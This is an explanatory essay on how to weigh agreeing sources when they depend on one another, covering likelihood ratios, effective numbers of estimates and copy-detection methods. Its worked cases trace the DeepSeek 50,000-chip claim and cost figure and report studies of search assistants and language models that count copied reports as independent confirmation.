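The conclusion holds even if Y is reliable. Someone who repeats everything said by a guru who is right 90% of the time is also right 90% of the time.

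The calculation also shows that Y adds evidence by repeating X's claim when Y is more likely to repeat it if it is true than if it is false. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. Y may reach the claim independently of X, as a separate eyewitness would, or Y may check X's reasons for flaws and agree only after finding none.

Suppose a news site checks other outlets' stories before repeating them, and as a result repeats 90% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones. Its repetition has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. If the original report about Larkmoor had a ratio of 4, the two together have a ratio of 6 and raise the probability from 20% to 60%, compared with 50% for the report alone. Four such sites would raise it to about 84% if their checks were independent. If all four checked by calling the same Larkmoor spokesman, their combined weight would be closer to that of one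 check.

When a site that filters stories doesn't repeat one, its silence is also evidence. The site ignores 10% of true stories and 40% of false ones, so its silence has a ratio of 0.25, which fully cancels the original report. A reader who counts the repetitions but not the sites that looked at the story and chose not to repeat it will be too confident, though in practice it is hard to know which sites looked.

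In *When experts disagree*, David Coady (2006) disputes Goldman's principle that non-independent opinions add nothing. Coady argues that the principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The paper gives a qualified defence of relying on how many experts hold a view.

The argument assumes that Y follows X. But people usually choose whom to follow, and a good choice is evidence that the source is reliable. Suppose an anonymous leaker is equally likely to be well informed, and right 90% of the time, or guessing, and right half the time. A specialist journalist follows 80% of well-informed leakers but only 20% of guessers, and repeats everything those leakers post. The leaker's claim alone has a likelihood ratio of 2.3, and the journalist's repetition raises it to 4.6. A reader who first gave the claim a 20% chance of being true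 would then give it 53%, instead of 37% from the leaker alone.

The journalist in this example never checks a claim, yet meets Goldman's condition for adding support, because a leaker whose claim is true is more likely to be the kind that the journalist follows. This is an exception to the idea that only people who check a claim can add support for it. But all the extra support comes from what the journalist's choice reveals about the leaker, so no number of similar followers could raise the ratio above 9, the value for a leaker known to be well informed. A reader who already knew from the leaker's record that the leaker was well informed would learn nothing from the followers.

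Coady also draws on research into information cascades, in which people decide one after another, seeing what earlier people decided. Suppose five reporters who start out undecided each have a private tip for or against the claim, with a likelihood ratio of 4. Each publishes the verdict that the evidence so far favours, or follows the private tip if the evidence is balanced. If the first two publish a "yes", both had tips in favour. The third will then publish a "yes" even with a tip against, because two tips outweigh one, and so will everyone after that. The five agreeing articles therefore have a combined ratio of 16, instead of the 1,024 that five tips in favour would give, even though every reporter had separate evidence and reasoned sensibly. The later reporters could fix this by publishing their tips along with their verdicts.

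Jennifer Lackey (2013) objects that a person can rely on a source without following it slavishly, by watching for signs that it has become unreliable and being ready to stop relying on it if they appear. But in Goldman's terms, such a person is more likely to repeat true claims than false ones, and so has a ratio above 1. Lackey's objection therefore counts against the slogan that dependent sources add nothing, but doesn't change the calculation.

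Barnett (2019) argues in *Belief dependence* that the value of agreement depends on whether one should have expected it. If it was certain in advance that two thinkers, or twenty, would agree, their shared belief is no stronger evidence than the belief of one of them alone. This applies to a guru's followers, and also to two analysts who have never met but run the same data through the same spreadsheet.

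When two sources are likely but not certain to agree, the reader has to ask why. Two independent observers who are each right 99% of the time will agree 98% of the time, and so will an observer and a follower who repeats 98% of what the observer says. Agreement from the second observer multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 99, while agreement from the follower leaves them unchanged. If the first observer is wrong, the second observer has a 1% chance of making the same mistake, and the follower has a 98% chance of repeating it. The most useful question about a second source is therefore whether it would still have agreed if the first had been wrong.

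John Pollock suggested to Goldman that when people know nothing about how two experts are connected, they may treat the experts' opinions as independent until they find a reason not to. Goldman disagreed, because experts in the same field often take their views from a third expert. Goldman's position seems much safer for news about AI training, because few people have seen any given training run and many sites write about it.

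The same reasoning applies when sources conflict. Suppose ten sites repeat one report that Larkmoor used another company's model, and two engineers with separate knowledge deny it. The ten sites count as one source, with a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour. If the engineers are equally reliable, each denial has a ratio of 4 against, so the combined evidence reduces the odds that Larkmoor used the model to a quarter of what they were.

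### Numerical estimates

Many claims about training are quantities, such as a number of chips or a total of FLOP. When ten analysts publish estimates, averaging them cancels out some of their errors, but only the errors that they don't share. A standard formula gives the effective number of independent estimates:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of estimates and *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. With ten estimates and *r* = 0.5, the effective number is 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8.

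The formula comes from the variance of an average, where variance is the square of the typical error. If each estimate has error variance *s*², the average of *n* estimates has variance *s*² × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n*. The average of *m* unrelated estimates has variance *s*² / *m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number.

Suppose each analyst's estimate of Larkmoor's chips has a typical error of 30%. The average of ten estimates with unrelated errors would have a typical error of about 9%. If the errors have a correlation of *r* = 0.5, it is about 22%. Ninety more analysts would barely help, because the effective number of independent estimates cannot exceed 1 / *r*, which is 2 here.

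The formula assumes that the reader takes a simple average, that the estimates are about equally accurate, that every pair is equally correlated, and that the estimates are not all too high or too low by some fixed amount. An analyst who has seen the purchase orders should get more weight than a simple average gives.

In practice, *r* is usually a guess. We can't infer it from how closely the ten figures agree, because ten accurate analysts and ten analysts with the same wrong assumption would both produce similar figures. Estimating *r* properly would require comparing the analysts' past estimates with the true figures, which companies seldom publish. The next best guide is the analysts' methods. Two analysts who start from the same shipment data and make the same assumption about who received the chips probably share most of their error.

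The effective number isn't enough to combine yes-or-no reports, because the correct answer also depends on how common such reports are, even when the ratio and the correlation stay the same. For two reports with *r* = 0.5, the effective number is 1.33, so using it would combine two ratios of 4 into 4<sup>1.33</sup>, or about 6.3, however common the reports are.

| Chance of a "yes" if true | Chance of a "yes" if false | Ratio for one report | Ratio for two, with *r* = 0.5 |
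|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 4 | 6.0 |
| 40% | 10% | 4 | 5.1 |
| 4% | 1% | 4 | 4.1 |

Leaks belong near the bottom of this table because most true facts about training runs never leak. When two leaks agree and the leakers are moderately correlated, the second leak adds almost no evidence.

The correlation may also differ between true and false claims. In the top row, the ratio for two reports drops to 5.3 if they are correlated only when the claim is false. If they are correlated only when it is true, the ratio is 18, higher than the 16 for independent reports. Dependence can therefore strengthen a case, but in public reporting the harmful kind, where sources make the same mistake, is probably much more common.

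### Is varied evidence always better?

Philosophers of science have long held that, other things being equal, varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more than uniform evidence does. They call this the variety-of-evidence thesis. It fits the arithmetic above, since different kinds of evidence are less likely to share a mistake. A wrong assumption about how much power each chip draws could mislead every analyst who relies on electricity supply, but it would not affect an engineer's account or a test of the finished model.

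Bovens and Hartmann (2003) found exceptions, which Pilditch and colleagues summarise. When nobody knows how reliable a measuring device is, a second positive result from it supports the hypothesis less than a result from a new device would, but it also makes the device look more reliable, which raises the value of both results. Which effect is larger depends on how reliable the device seemed at the start.

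In their model, a device either works and is always right, or is broken and gives random answers. Suppose a device has a 20% chance of working, and a broken one says yes 20% of the time. Two "yes" answers from one device give a combined likelihood ratio of 7.25, against about 5.1 for one "yes" from each of two devices. The single device gives stronger evidence here because a broken device rarely says yes twice, so two positive answers suggest that it works. If the device has a 60% chance of working, two devices give stronger evidence, with a ratio of 72 against 38.5 for two answers from one device.

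This exception depends on the broken device answering at random each time. Claveau (2013) pointed out that an unreliable source may instead be biased in one direction. A biased source that gives a "yes" once will give it again, so in the example above, its second "yes" leaves the ratio at 2.25, while a "yes" from each of two separate sources raises it to 5.1. Claveau found that with this change, the thesis holds when comparing full independence with full dependence. With degrees of independence in between, more independence is still not always better.

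Agreement between two reporters from the same newsroom can be stronger evidence than agreement between two from unconnected newsrooms. Suppose each newsroom has a 20% chance of having good standards. Reporters at a good newsroom are always right, while those at a bad one invent their stories separately, each saying yes 20% of the time whether or not the claim is true. If both reporters work for the same newsroom, they are 7.25 times as likely to both say yes when the claim is true as when it is false. For reporters from unconnected newsrooms, the ratio is only 5.1. Shared standards help here because reporters who invent their stories separately seldom tell the same one. The advantage disappears if they talk to each other before publishing.

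For claims about training runs, people are usually more like Claveau's biased sources than like random devices. A hoaxer who has posted that Larkmoor used another company's model will probably stick to the story, so a second post from the same account adds little evidence. A second measurement with the same instrument can add more if the instrument's faults are random and unlikely to produce the same wrong reading twice.

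## Tracing a claim back to its first source

A reader has to find the root sources before counting them. Writers on AI usually link to the article they read rather than to the person who first made the claim, so the reader must follow the links back one page at a time.

1. Write down the exact claim. "DeepSeek has 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips" leaves open which chips, on what date, and whether "has" means owning, renting or sharing them.
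2. Follow the attribution back one step. Open the page that the writer cites and find the passage. If the writer cites nothing, search for the number and any unusual wording among earlier pages.
3. Date the version found there. The day someone made a statement, the day a page carried it and the day someone last edited that page can all differ.
4. Archive the page, and note the time and the paragraph. Editors change pages, and publishers move them behind paywalls.
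5. Compare the wording with the later version. Check the number, the thing counted, the verb, the speaker and any hedge.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the trail reaches someone with direct access to the facts, or a dead end such as an unnamed informant or an unpublished calculation. Record which of the two it was.

It is easy to stop tracing a claim too early, because a well-known executive on television looks like the original source even when he is repeating something he read.

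### Fifty thousand chips

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model, V3, and said it had trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Many Americans suspected the company had far more.

The argument was about Nvidia's Hopper chips, which come in several versions. American rules barred the H100 from China. Nvidia made the H800 for Chinese buyers, with the same computing power as the H100 but slower links between chips, and could sell it in China until October 2023. It could still sell the weaker H20 there in January 2025.

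TweakTown's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs says CEO* credits the figure to "DeepSeek CEO" in its opening line, but the quotations further down come from Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, an American company that supplies training data. The claim would be remarkable coming from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who would know the number and would be admitting that his company held banned chips. TweakTown names its source as the hardware site Wccftech, where Zafar's *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs* had a headline ending in "Says AI CEO", meaning the head of an AI company. Someone at TweakTown apparently took this to mean DeepSeek's CEO.

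Zafar's article leads to a CNBC interview, which TipRanks' *Musk and Scale AI's CEO Suggest that DeepSeek Has More NVDA Chips* dates to 23 January. Newsio's *Scale AI CEO says China has quickly caught the U.S* (2025), apparently a copy of CNBC's own story, places the interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos on a Thursday, which is consistent with that date. McKenna (2025), in *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*, quotes Wang: "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s". Wang did not give his source. Scale's customers included OpenAI, Google and Meta, so he may well have heard industry gossip, but nothing suggests that he had seen DeepSeek's machines or invoices.

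On 27 January Elon Musk replied "Obviously" to a clip of the interview. He gave no sign of knowing anything beyond the clip, so his agreement adds almost no evidence.

When there is no attribution left to follow, the next step is to look for earlier versions of the claim. The technology newsletter Stratechery guessed on the same day that Wang's source was a November 2024 post by Dylan Patel, founder of the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis. Patel had written that DeepSeek had "over 50k Hopper GPUs", in reply to people who thought it had only 10,000 older A100 chips. If the guess is right, Wang replaced "Hopper" with "H100", and so described a mix of chips, many of them legal, as 50,000 banned ones.

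Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made this mistake. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he corrected his earlier remarks about "50,000 H100's", explaining that he had assumed "Hopper" meant the H100, the best-known chip of that generation. His correction makes it more plausible that Wang made the same mistake. Wang could still have had his own informant, but that informant would have had to arrive at the same round number.

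*DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published by SemiAnalysis on 31 January, said that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, but not to 50,000 H100s "as some have claimed". It estimated that DeepSeek had about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with many more H20s on order. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and the two companies used them for financial trading as well as for AI.

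Amodei's essay credits SemiAnalysis with the same mix of chips that appears in *DeepSeek Debates*, but that report may not be his source. Willison was already discussing the essay on 29 January, two days before *DeepSeek Debates* came out. Either SemiAnalysis had given the mix somewhere else first, or Amodei edited his essay afterwards.

The earliest public version of the claim is an analyst's estimate from SemiAnalysis, and every later version may depend on it. Patel and colleagues introduce the figure with "we believe" and refer readers to their own Accelerator Model for the detail. They may have had good contacts among chip suppliers, but outsiders cannot trace the number further without seeing the model's inputs.

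The best-known Chinese denial was no closer to the facts. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek*, describe a closed-door meeting of researchers and investors on 26 January, hosted by the venture capital firm Shixiang. *DeepSeek interview 2025 01 27* (2025) is apparently a translation of notes from that meeting. In it, a speaker rejects Wang's number and says that DeepSeek had 10,000 A100s and possibly 3,000 H800s, citing only "public information". Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek* seems to be another translation of the same notes, so the two pages report a single denial. The denial is also broader than Wang's claim, since the speaker rejected 50,000 chips of any kind.

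### Recording the trail as a graph

A useful record of a search like this lists each wording of each claim separately, with an arrow to the version it came from. A list of links works poorly because one page often contains several claims with different origins. McKenna's article, for example, contains Wang's chip figure, DeepSeek's cost figure and an investor's criticism of the cost figure.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a vocabulary for such graphs, in 2013. An *entity* is a thing with a history, such as one version of a claim. An *activity*, such as an interview or a rewrite, makes or changes entities. An *agent* is a person or organisation responsible for an entity or activity. Named relations connect them. For example, Zafar's version *wasDerivedFrom* Wang's and *wasAttributedTo* Zafar. PROV also has terms for a quotation,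 a revision and a primary source, which is something that an agent with direct experience of the topic produced at the time.

A derivation in PROV can preserve a claim's meaning or distort it, so the record needs an extra column for what changed. The table below includes that column for the 50,000-chip claim. It covers two later retellings of the SemiAnalysis estimate, Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* and a summary in a repost of that article, and the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune's retelling of Wang's claim. Dates marked "or later" are based on events that the articles mention.

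| | Date | Who | Wording | Came from | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | November 2024 | Patel | "over 50k Hopper GPUs" | Unknown | |
| B | 23 January 2025 | Wang | "about 50,000 H100s" | Probably A | Hopper became H100 |
| C | 23–27 January | Zafar | 50,000 H100s, "Says AI CEO" | B | The headline lost "my understanding" |
| D | After C | TweakTown | The same figure, from "DeepSeek CEO" | C | The speaker |
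| E | 27 January | Musk | "Obviously" | B | A belief became a certainty |
| F | 27 January or later | The Express Tribune | Wang "confirmed" the use of H100s | B, perhaps through other articles | A belief became a confirmation |
| G | By 29 January | Amodei | 50,000 "Hopper generation chips", as reported | SemiAnalysis, version unclear | He corrected his own "H100" |
| H | 31 January | Patel and colleagues | "access to around 50,000 Hopper GPUs" | A | They added the mix and the sharing |
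| I | 31 January or later | Tom's Hardware | "a fleet of 50,000" | H | Access became possession |
| J | After I | Repost of *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* | "owns 50,000" | I | Possession became ownership |

Nearly every change made the claim stronger or simpler, though some writers were more careful. Sherwood News' *The trillion-dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek's Nvidia GPUs* (2025), for example, called Wang's remark a suspicion and added that there was no evidence of DeepSeek smuggling H100s.

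The word "probably" in row B matters because the whole table has one original source if Wang relied on Patel, but two if he had his own informant. Someone who copies the table without that word will unintentionally present an open question as settled.

A fuller record would also give the time of retrieval, the place in the text, and a hash, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. The website AI for Less Suffering keeps records like this for Amodei's essay. Its entry for the chip claim names the section of the essay, classifies the evidence as a journalistic report, and includes his warning that "we can't be certain it is true".

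### The $5.576 million run

DeepSeek's famous cost figure takes only one step to trace to its source, the company's own paper on V3. DeepSeek counted in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour).

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 |

At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total comes to $5.576 million. The paper's next sentence, which Stratechery quoted in full, excludes the cost of earlier research and of experiments on architectures, algorithms and data.

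Many retellings left out that sentence and presented the cost of one run as the cost of catching up with American companies that had spent billions. Some also applied the figure to R1, although DeepSeek had calculated it for V3. McKenna wrote that DeepSeek claimed to have made R1 in two months for under $6 million, and TechSpot also gave the $5.576 million figure for R1.

The $2 per GPU-hour is an assumption too. Allen made this clear in testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives by calling it an estimated cost. Patel and colleagues say that DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres. If so, the $5.576 million is what the hours would have cost at market rates, and DeepSeek may never have paid that sum.

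Corrections can also contain errors. Patel and colleagues rightly objected that the $6 million figure left out most of the cost of developing the model, and they put DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. But they described the $6 million as the cost of pre-training alone. Pre-training accounts for about 96% of the hours, or $5.33 million, so the error is small.

The counts of 50,000 and 2,048 chips could both be right, although Tom's Hardware presented the larger one as undermining the account of a cheap model trained on 2,048. The 2,048 chips were used for one run, while the 50,000 were all the chips that DeepSeek and High-Flyer could use for any purpose. Patel and colleagues point out that all the large developers own far more chips than they commit to a single run. The same distinction limits an argument from Stratechery, which noted that many of V3's design choices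 make sense only on chips with the H800's slow connections. This is good evidence about the chips used in the V3 run, but weak evidence about what else the company owned.

Finding the first source shows who the figure came from, but not whether it is true. Amodei accepted the $6 million for the sake of argument, though he noted that outsiders can verify V3's size but not the number of tokens DeepSeek trained it on.

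### What the 2026 leak adds

On 23 July 2026, a document began to circulate that seemed to record DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answering investors' questions for about four hours. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026) called the document a PDF "claiming to be the transcript". Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China's compute bottleneck* (2026) dates the meeting to May, so any chip count in the document describes DeepSeek about two months before the leak.

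The retellings soon diverged. *DeepSeek's leaked investor call* (Beliūnas, 2026) described a "20,000-GPU fleet", while Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei's AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* reported computing resources equivalent to roughly 20,000 H100s. The first figure is a number of chips and the second is a number of H100-equivalents, so treating them as the same repeats the confusion of January 2025.

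If Digital Citizen's version is right, it allows a rough check on the older claims. By their specification sheets, an H800 computes as fast as an H100, and an H20 about 15% as fast. Suppose that SemiAnalysis was right about the 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s, and that the other 30,000 Hopper chips were all H20s. The collection would then have had the capacity of about 24,500 H100s:

10,000 + 10,000 + 30,000 × 0.15 = 24,500

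Wang's 50,000 H100s would have had twice that capacity, and two and a half times what Liang reportedly claimed more than a year later. The leak therefore counts against Wang's version. It fits SemiAnalysis's estimate better, but Liang's figure is still lower, and DeepSeek is unlikely to have shrunk during a boom. The estimate may have been a little high, or Liang may have left out chips that belonged to High-Flyer.

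Liang also had reasons to give investors a low number. He was raising money to buy more computing power, and smuggled chips, if DeepSeek had any, would have been awkward to mention in front of an audience. The leak makes it less likely that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s but doesn't rule it out.

*The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that Liang also spoke of an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, which he rated as equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's newer B-series chips. An allocation may include chips that have not yet arrived, and the figure does not show whether DeepSeek used any of them to train V4. Cunningham found the four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference but much too generous to Huawei for large-scale pre-training. This is consistent with a speaker who knew the hardware, but a well-read forger could also have produced the estimate.

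DeepSeek's reaction is better evidence that the document is genuine. *DeepSeek said to tell backers funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported that, days after the remarks spread online, the company told prospective investors it was suspending its second funding round. If the document were forged, the company would more likely have denounced it. But Fan and Li's sources for the suspension were "people familiar with the matter", so the case for trusting one leak depends partly on people whom outsiders cannot identify.

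### Anonymous sources

Readers can trace a claim from an anonymous source only as far as the reporter. The reporter and usually an editor know who the source is and how that person got the information. Readers don't, so they have to judge the claim by the outlet's record and whatever description of the source it prints.

Fan and Li's Bloomberg story also appeared in Fortune, and the shared byline shows that the two are one report. It is harder to tell whether two outlets that did their own reporting spoke to the same person. On 14 July, Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026), in the technology publication The Information, had described DeepSeek's plans for the same funding round, citing "three people with knowledge of the matter". According to Fan and Li, DeepSeek told its prospective investors about the pause verbally, so few people could have known of it at first hand. The Information's sources may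 have come from the same small group.

The two reports make different claims, but the problem becomes serious when outlets report the same claim. If there is an even chance that both reporters spoke to the same informant, the second report loses most of the support it would otherwise add.

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies did not account for how much of their evidence came from one man. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The Germans passed on his account, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated nearly 100 reports from him in 2000 and 2001. But the Germans would not let the Americans question him freely, and CIA officers did not get to interview him until March 2004. In 2005, the official commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded that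 virtually all of the agencies' information on the laboratories had come from Curveball, and that he had made it up.

The agencies also thought they had corroboration. The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned in May 2002 that one of the supporting informants was a fabricator, but nobody withdrew his report, and the official estimate of Iraq's weapons that October still used it. With a graph of claims, an analyst could have followed the arrows from the discredited informant to every document that relied on him.

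Readers of news reports can't demand informants' names, but they can consider whether the informants could have seen different things. A chip supplier who describes deliveries and an engineer who describes a training run probably learned about the chips separately. Close agreement on an odd detail or a mistake suggests a shared informant. Counting informants can mislead, because three investors who heard Liang speak at the same meeting are all relying on him for the number of chips DeepSeek has.

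## Recognising copied reports and counting them once

When a claim appears on dozens of pages, tracing every page to its root source takes too long. Grouping the pages that look like copies and tracing one from each group is faster.

Pages can copy the same text, repeat the same claim, or rely on the same informant. Software finds copied text in seconds. Finding a reworded claim takes more work because the reader has to compare facts instead of phrases. If two reporters separately called the same informant, their articles may not share a single sentence, and there may be nothing in either one that reveals the link.

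### Matching text

Suppose two sites publish these sentences about Larkmoor, the made-up company from the earlier examples.

- A: "Larkmoor trained its model on 20,000 chips."
- B: "Larkmoor trained its model on 20,000 processors."

The usual method breaks each text into shingles, which are overlapping runs of a fixed number of words. With three-word shingles, sentence A gives "Larkmoor trained its", "trained its model", "its model on", "model on 20,000" and "on 20,000 chips". Sentence B gives the same first four and then "on 20,000 processors".

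The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles in the two texts combined. Here it is 4 / 6, or 0.67. Identical texts score 1, and texts with no shingles in common score 0.

Comparing every pair in a large collection is slow, since 200,000 articles make about 20 billion pairs. A technique called MinHash replaces each article with a short list of numbers that are quick to compare.

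1. A hash function gives each shingle a number that looks random but is always the same for that shingle.
2. The computer keeps only the lowest number among an article's shingles.
3. It checks whether two articles have the same lowest number.
4. It repeats this with other hash functions. The share of matches is an estimate of the Jaccard similarity.

The table works through this for A and B with three made-up hash functions.

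| Shingle | Found in | Hash 1 | Hash 2 | Hash 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkmoor trained its | A and B | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| trained its model | A and B | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| its model on | A and B | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| model on 20,000 | A and B | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| on 20,000 chips | A | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| on 20,000 processors | B | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Lowest number in A | | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest number in B | | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The lowest numbers match for two of the three functions, which gives an estimate of 0.67. The method works because the lowest of the six numbers is equally likely to fall on any of the six shingles. The articles match only if it falls on one of the four shingles they share, because otherwise only one article contains it. The chance of a match is therefore 4 / 6, which is the Jaccard similarity. Three functions gave exactly the right answer here only because of the numbers chosen. With 64 functions, the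 typical error for this pair would be about 0.06.

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) used 64 functions and five-word shingles to compare 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019. They counted two articles as copies if their estimated similarity was at least 0.6. By that standard, 18.9% of the articles had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share was higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and many articles' copies were not in it.

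They then sorted 150 of the matched pairs by cause. News-agency stories accounted for 52, sharing between titles with the same owner for 40, syndication for 22, press releases for 8, and an aggregator for 1. The other 27 pairs matched only because of boilerplate such as login pages and paywall notices. Deleting lines that appeared in 20 or more articles raised the share of real copies among the matches from 82% to 97%.

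Text matching works well on lightly edited copies. When Metales and colleagues removed the agency credit, the first line and the last 30% of the text from each of 200 articles, text matching still linked 92% of them to their originals. But when three language models each rewrote the same 200 articles, it linked none of the 600 rewrites.

Changing one word changes every shingle that contains it. With five-word shingles, an editor who replaces every fifth word keeps 80% of the words but none of the shingles. The sentence "The company used 20,000 chips to train the model" makes the same claim as sentence A but shares no three-word shingle with it. Translation changes nearly every word. Language models can now rewrite articles in seconds at almost no cost, so text matching probably misses a larger share of copies today than it did in news from 2017 to 2019.

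### Matching claims

Names, numbers, dates and quotations usually survive rewriting, so Metales and colleagues used them to measure how much new information a later article contains. Their program lists these items in both articles, then calculates the share of the later article's items that are missing from the earlier one. If the later article has ten items and eight are in the earlier one, its novelty is 0.2. The program treats any article with a novelty below 0.4 as a copy.

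This test caught 91% of the rewrites by phi4, a small Microsoft model, and 74% when phi4 was told to add invented details. It did much worse on articles by journalists, catching only 11 of 63 pairs that came from the same source. Journalists who rework a press release or agency story usually add names and figures. Text matching did better on those 63 pairs because some of the journalists had kept long passages. It ranked a same-source pair as more alike than an independent pair about 90% of the time, compared with just over 60% for the tests based on names and figures. A reader should therefore try both kinds of test.

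Someone comparing articles by hand can also consider how likely each match would be without copying.

- **Figures.** Two analysts who estimate Larkmoor's chips separately might both arrive at 20,000, but hardly at 19,730. Two people who each count the generators at a site should get the same number, however exact, because they are counting the same generators. If two trackers print the same unusual estimate, one may have imported the other's data.
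- **Quotations.** Two reporters at one press conference will quote the same words without copying each other, though they still have only one root source. If the speaker used Chinese, identical English wording suggests that both articles took the same translation.
- **Dates.** A writer who copies "last Tuesday" a week later puts the event on the wrong day.
- **Odd details.** A misspelt name or an unusual unit is hard to explain without a common origin.

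Chinese has a single word for a hundred million, so a Chinese article gives 285 billion parameters as 2,850 hundred million, and a search for "285" will miss it.

Matching details show that two articles are about the same thing, but not that they agree. "Larkmoor confirmed that it used 20,000 chips" and "Larkmoor denied that it used 20,000 chips" contain the same names and figures.

### Shared errors

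Accurate sources often agree without copying each other, but they seldom make the same mistake independently. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) develops this idea into a method for detecting copying between websites.

Suppose two sites each answer the same question about a training run, such as which month it began. A site that finds its own answer is wrong with probability *ε* = 0.2. There are *n* = 10 possible wrong answers, all equally likely. If one site copies from the other, it copies each answer with probability *c* = 0.8 and otherwise finds its own.

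If the sites are independent, both are right with probability (1 − *ε*)². Each gives a particular wrong answer with probability *ε* / *n*, so both give that answer with probability (*ε* / *n*)². There are *n* possible wrong answers, so the probability that both sites give the same wrong answer is *ε*² / *n*.

If one site sometimes copies the other, their answers can agree in two ways. With probability *c*, the copier takes the other site's answer, which is right with probability 1 − *ε* and wrong with probability *ε*. With probability 1 − *c*, it finds its own answer, and the calculations for independent sites apply.

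| The two sites give | If independent | If one copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true answer | (1 − *ε*)² = 0.64 | *c*(1 − *ε*) + (1 − *c*)(1 − *ε*)² = 0.768 | 1.2 |
| The same false answer | *ε*² / *n* = 0.004 | *cε* + (1 − *c*)*ε*² / *n* = 0.1608 | 40.2 |
| Different answers | 1 − 0.64 − 0.004 = 0.356 | (1 − *c*) × 0.356 = 0.0712 | 0.2 |

The last column is the likelihood ratio for copying. A reader who initially sees a 20% chance that one site copies the other should raise that estimate only to 30% after finding three true answers in common. One shared false answer should raise it from 20% to 91%, or only to 29% if the sites also differ on two other facts.

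Detecting copies with this method requires knowing which answers are false, which is what the copy detection is meant to help find out. Dong and colleagues therefore alternate between the two problems. Their program estimates who copies whom, discounts the copies, chooses the true answers by vote, and uses those answers to estimate the copying again.

In their small example, five sites list the employers of five researchers. Two sites copy from a third, with a few slips, and a simple majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong. At first the program also assigns a 0.87 probability of copying to the other two sites, which are independent, because they agree on three answers. Once it classes those three answers as true, that probability drops to 0.18, while the probabilities for the real copiers stay high. It then gets four employers right, and all five once it also weighs each site's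 accuracy.

They also tested the method on the author lists that 877 online bookshops gave for 1,263 books, and checked 100 of the books against their covers. Majority voting got 71% of the lists right, allowing for copying raised this to 83%, and also weighing the shops' accuracy raised it to 87%. The ten shops that others seemed to copy most were not especially good sources, since a vote among those ten alone got only 58% right.

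The factor of 40 depends on the ten wrong answers being equally likely. If one popular mistake accounts for 90% of errors, two sites that share it are only 4.6 times more likely to be copying. The "H100" in the DeepSeek chip claim was probably a popular mistake.

Copying is also hard to detect with this method when the source is good, because there are few errors to share, as *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out. Another difficulty is that most articles about a training run contain only a handful of checkable facts, whereas bookshops list hundreds of books. A reader can gather more facts by comparing two outlets over many stories instead of one.

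### Repeated pages in machine-assisted research

Many people now research claims like these with an AI assistant that searches the web and cites its sources. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant run by the Chinese company Tencent, all of which had passed an automatic check for correctness. In 85 of them (33.2%), the assistant cited several pages that traced back to too few independent original sources. Since the answers were correct, the figure measures how often the citations overstated the evidence, not how often they misled anyone, and it covers only one service.

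Metales and colleagues tested whether language models treat copied reports as confirmation. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, so that the models could not rely on prior knowledge, and presented each claim in reports from invented news outlets. The table gives the share of false claims that each model accepted as true.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they are one wire story | Three reports in different words |
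|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 (14 billion parameters) | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

A model that counted sources correctly would accept a claim backed by three copies with the note about as often as a claim backed by one report. The note had almost no effect on the two small models. Gemini 2.5 Pro discounted the copies too heavily. With the note, it accepted none of the false claims and none of the true claims about invented people, although one wire story is still one report. Copies with different wording persuaded it completely, even though a copier can easily reword a story.

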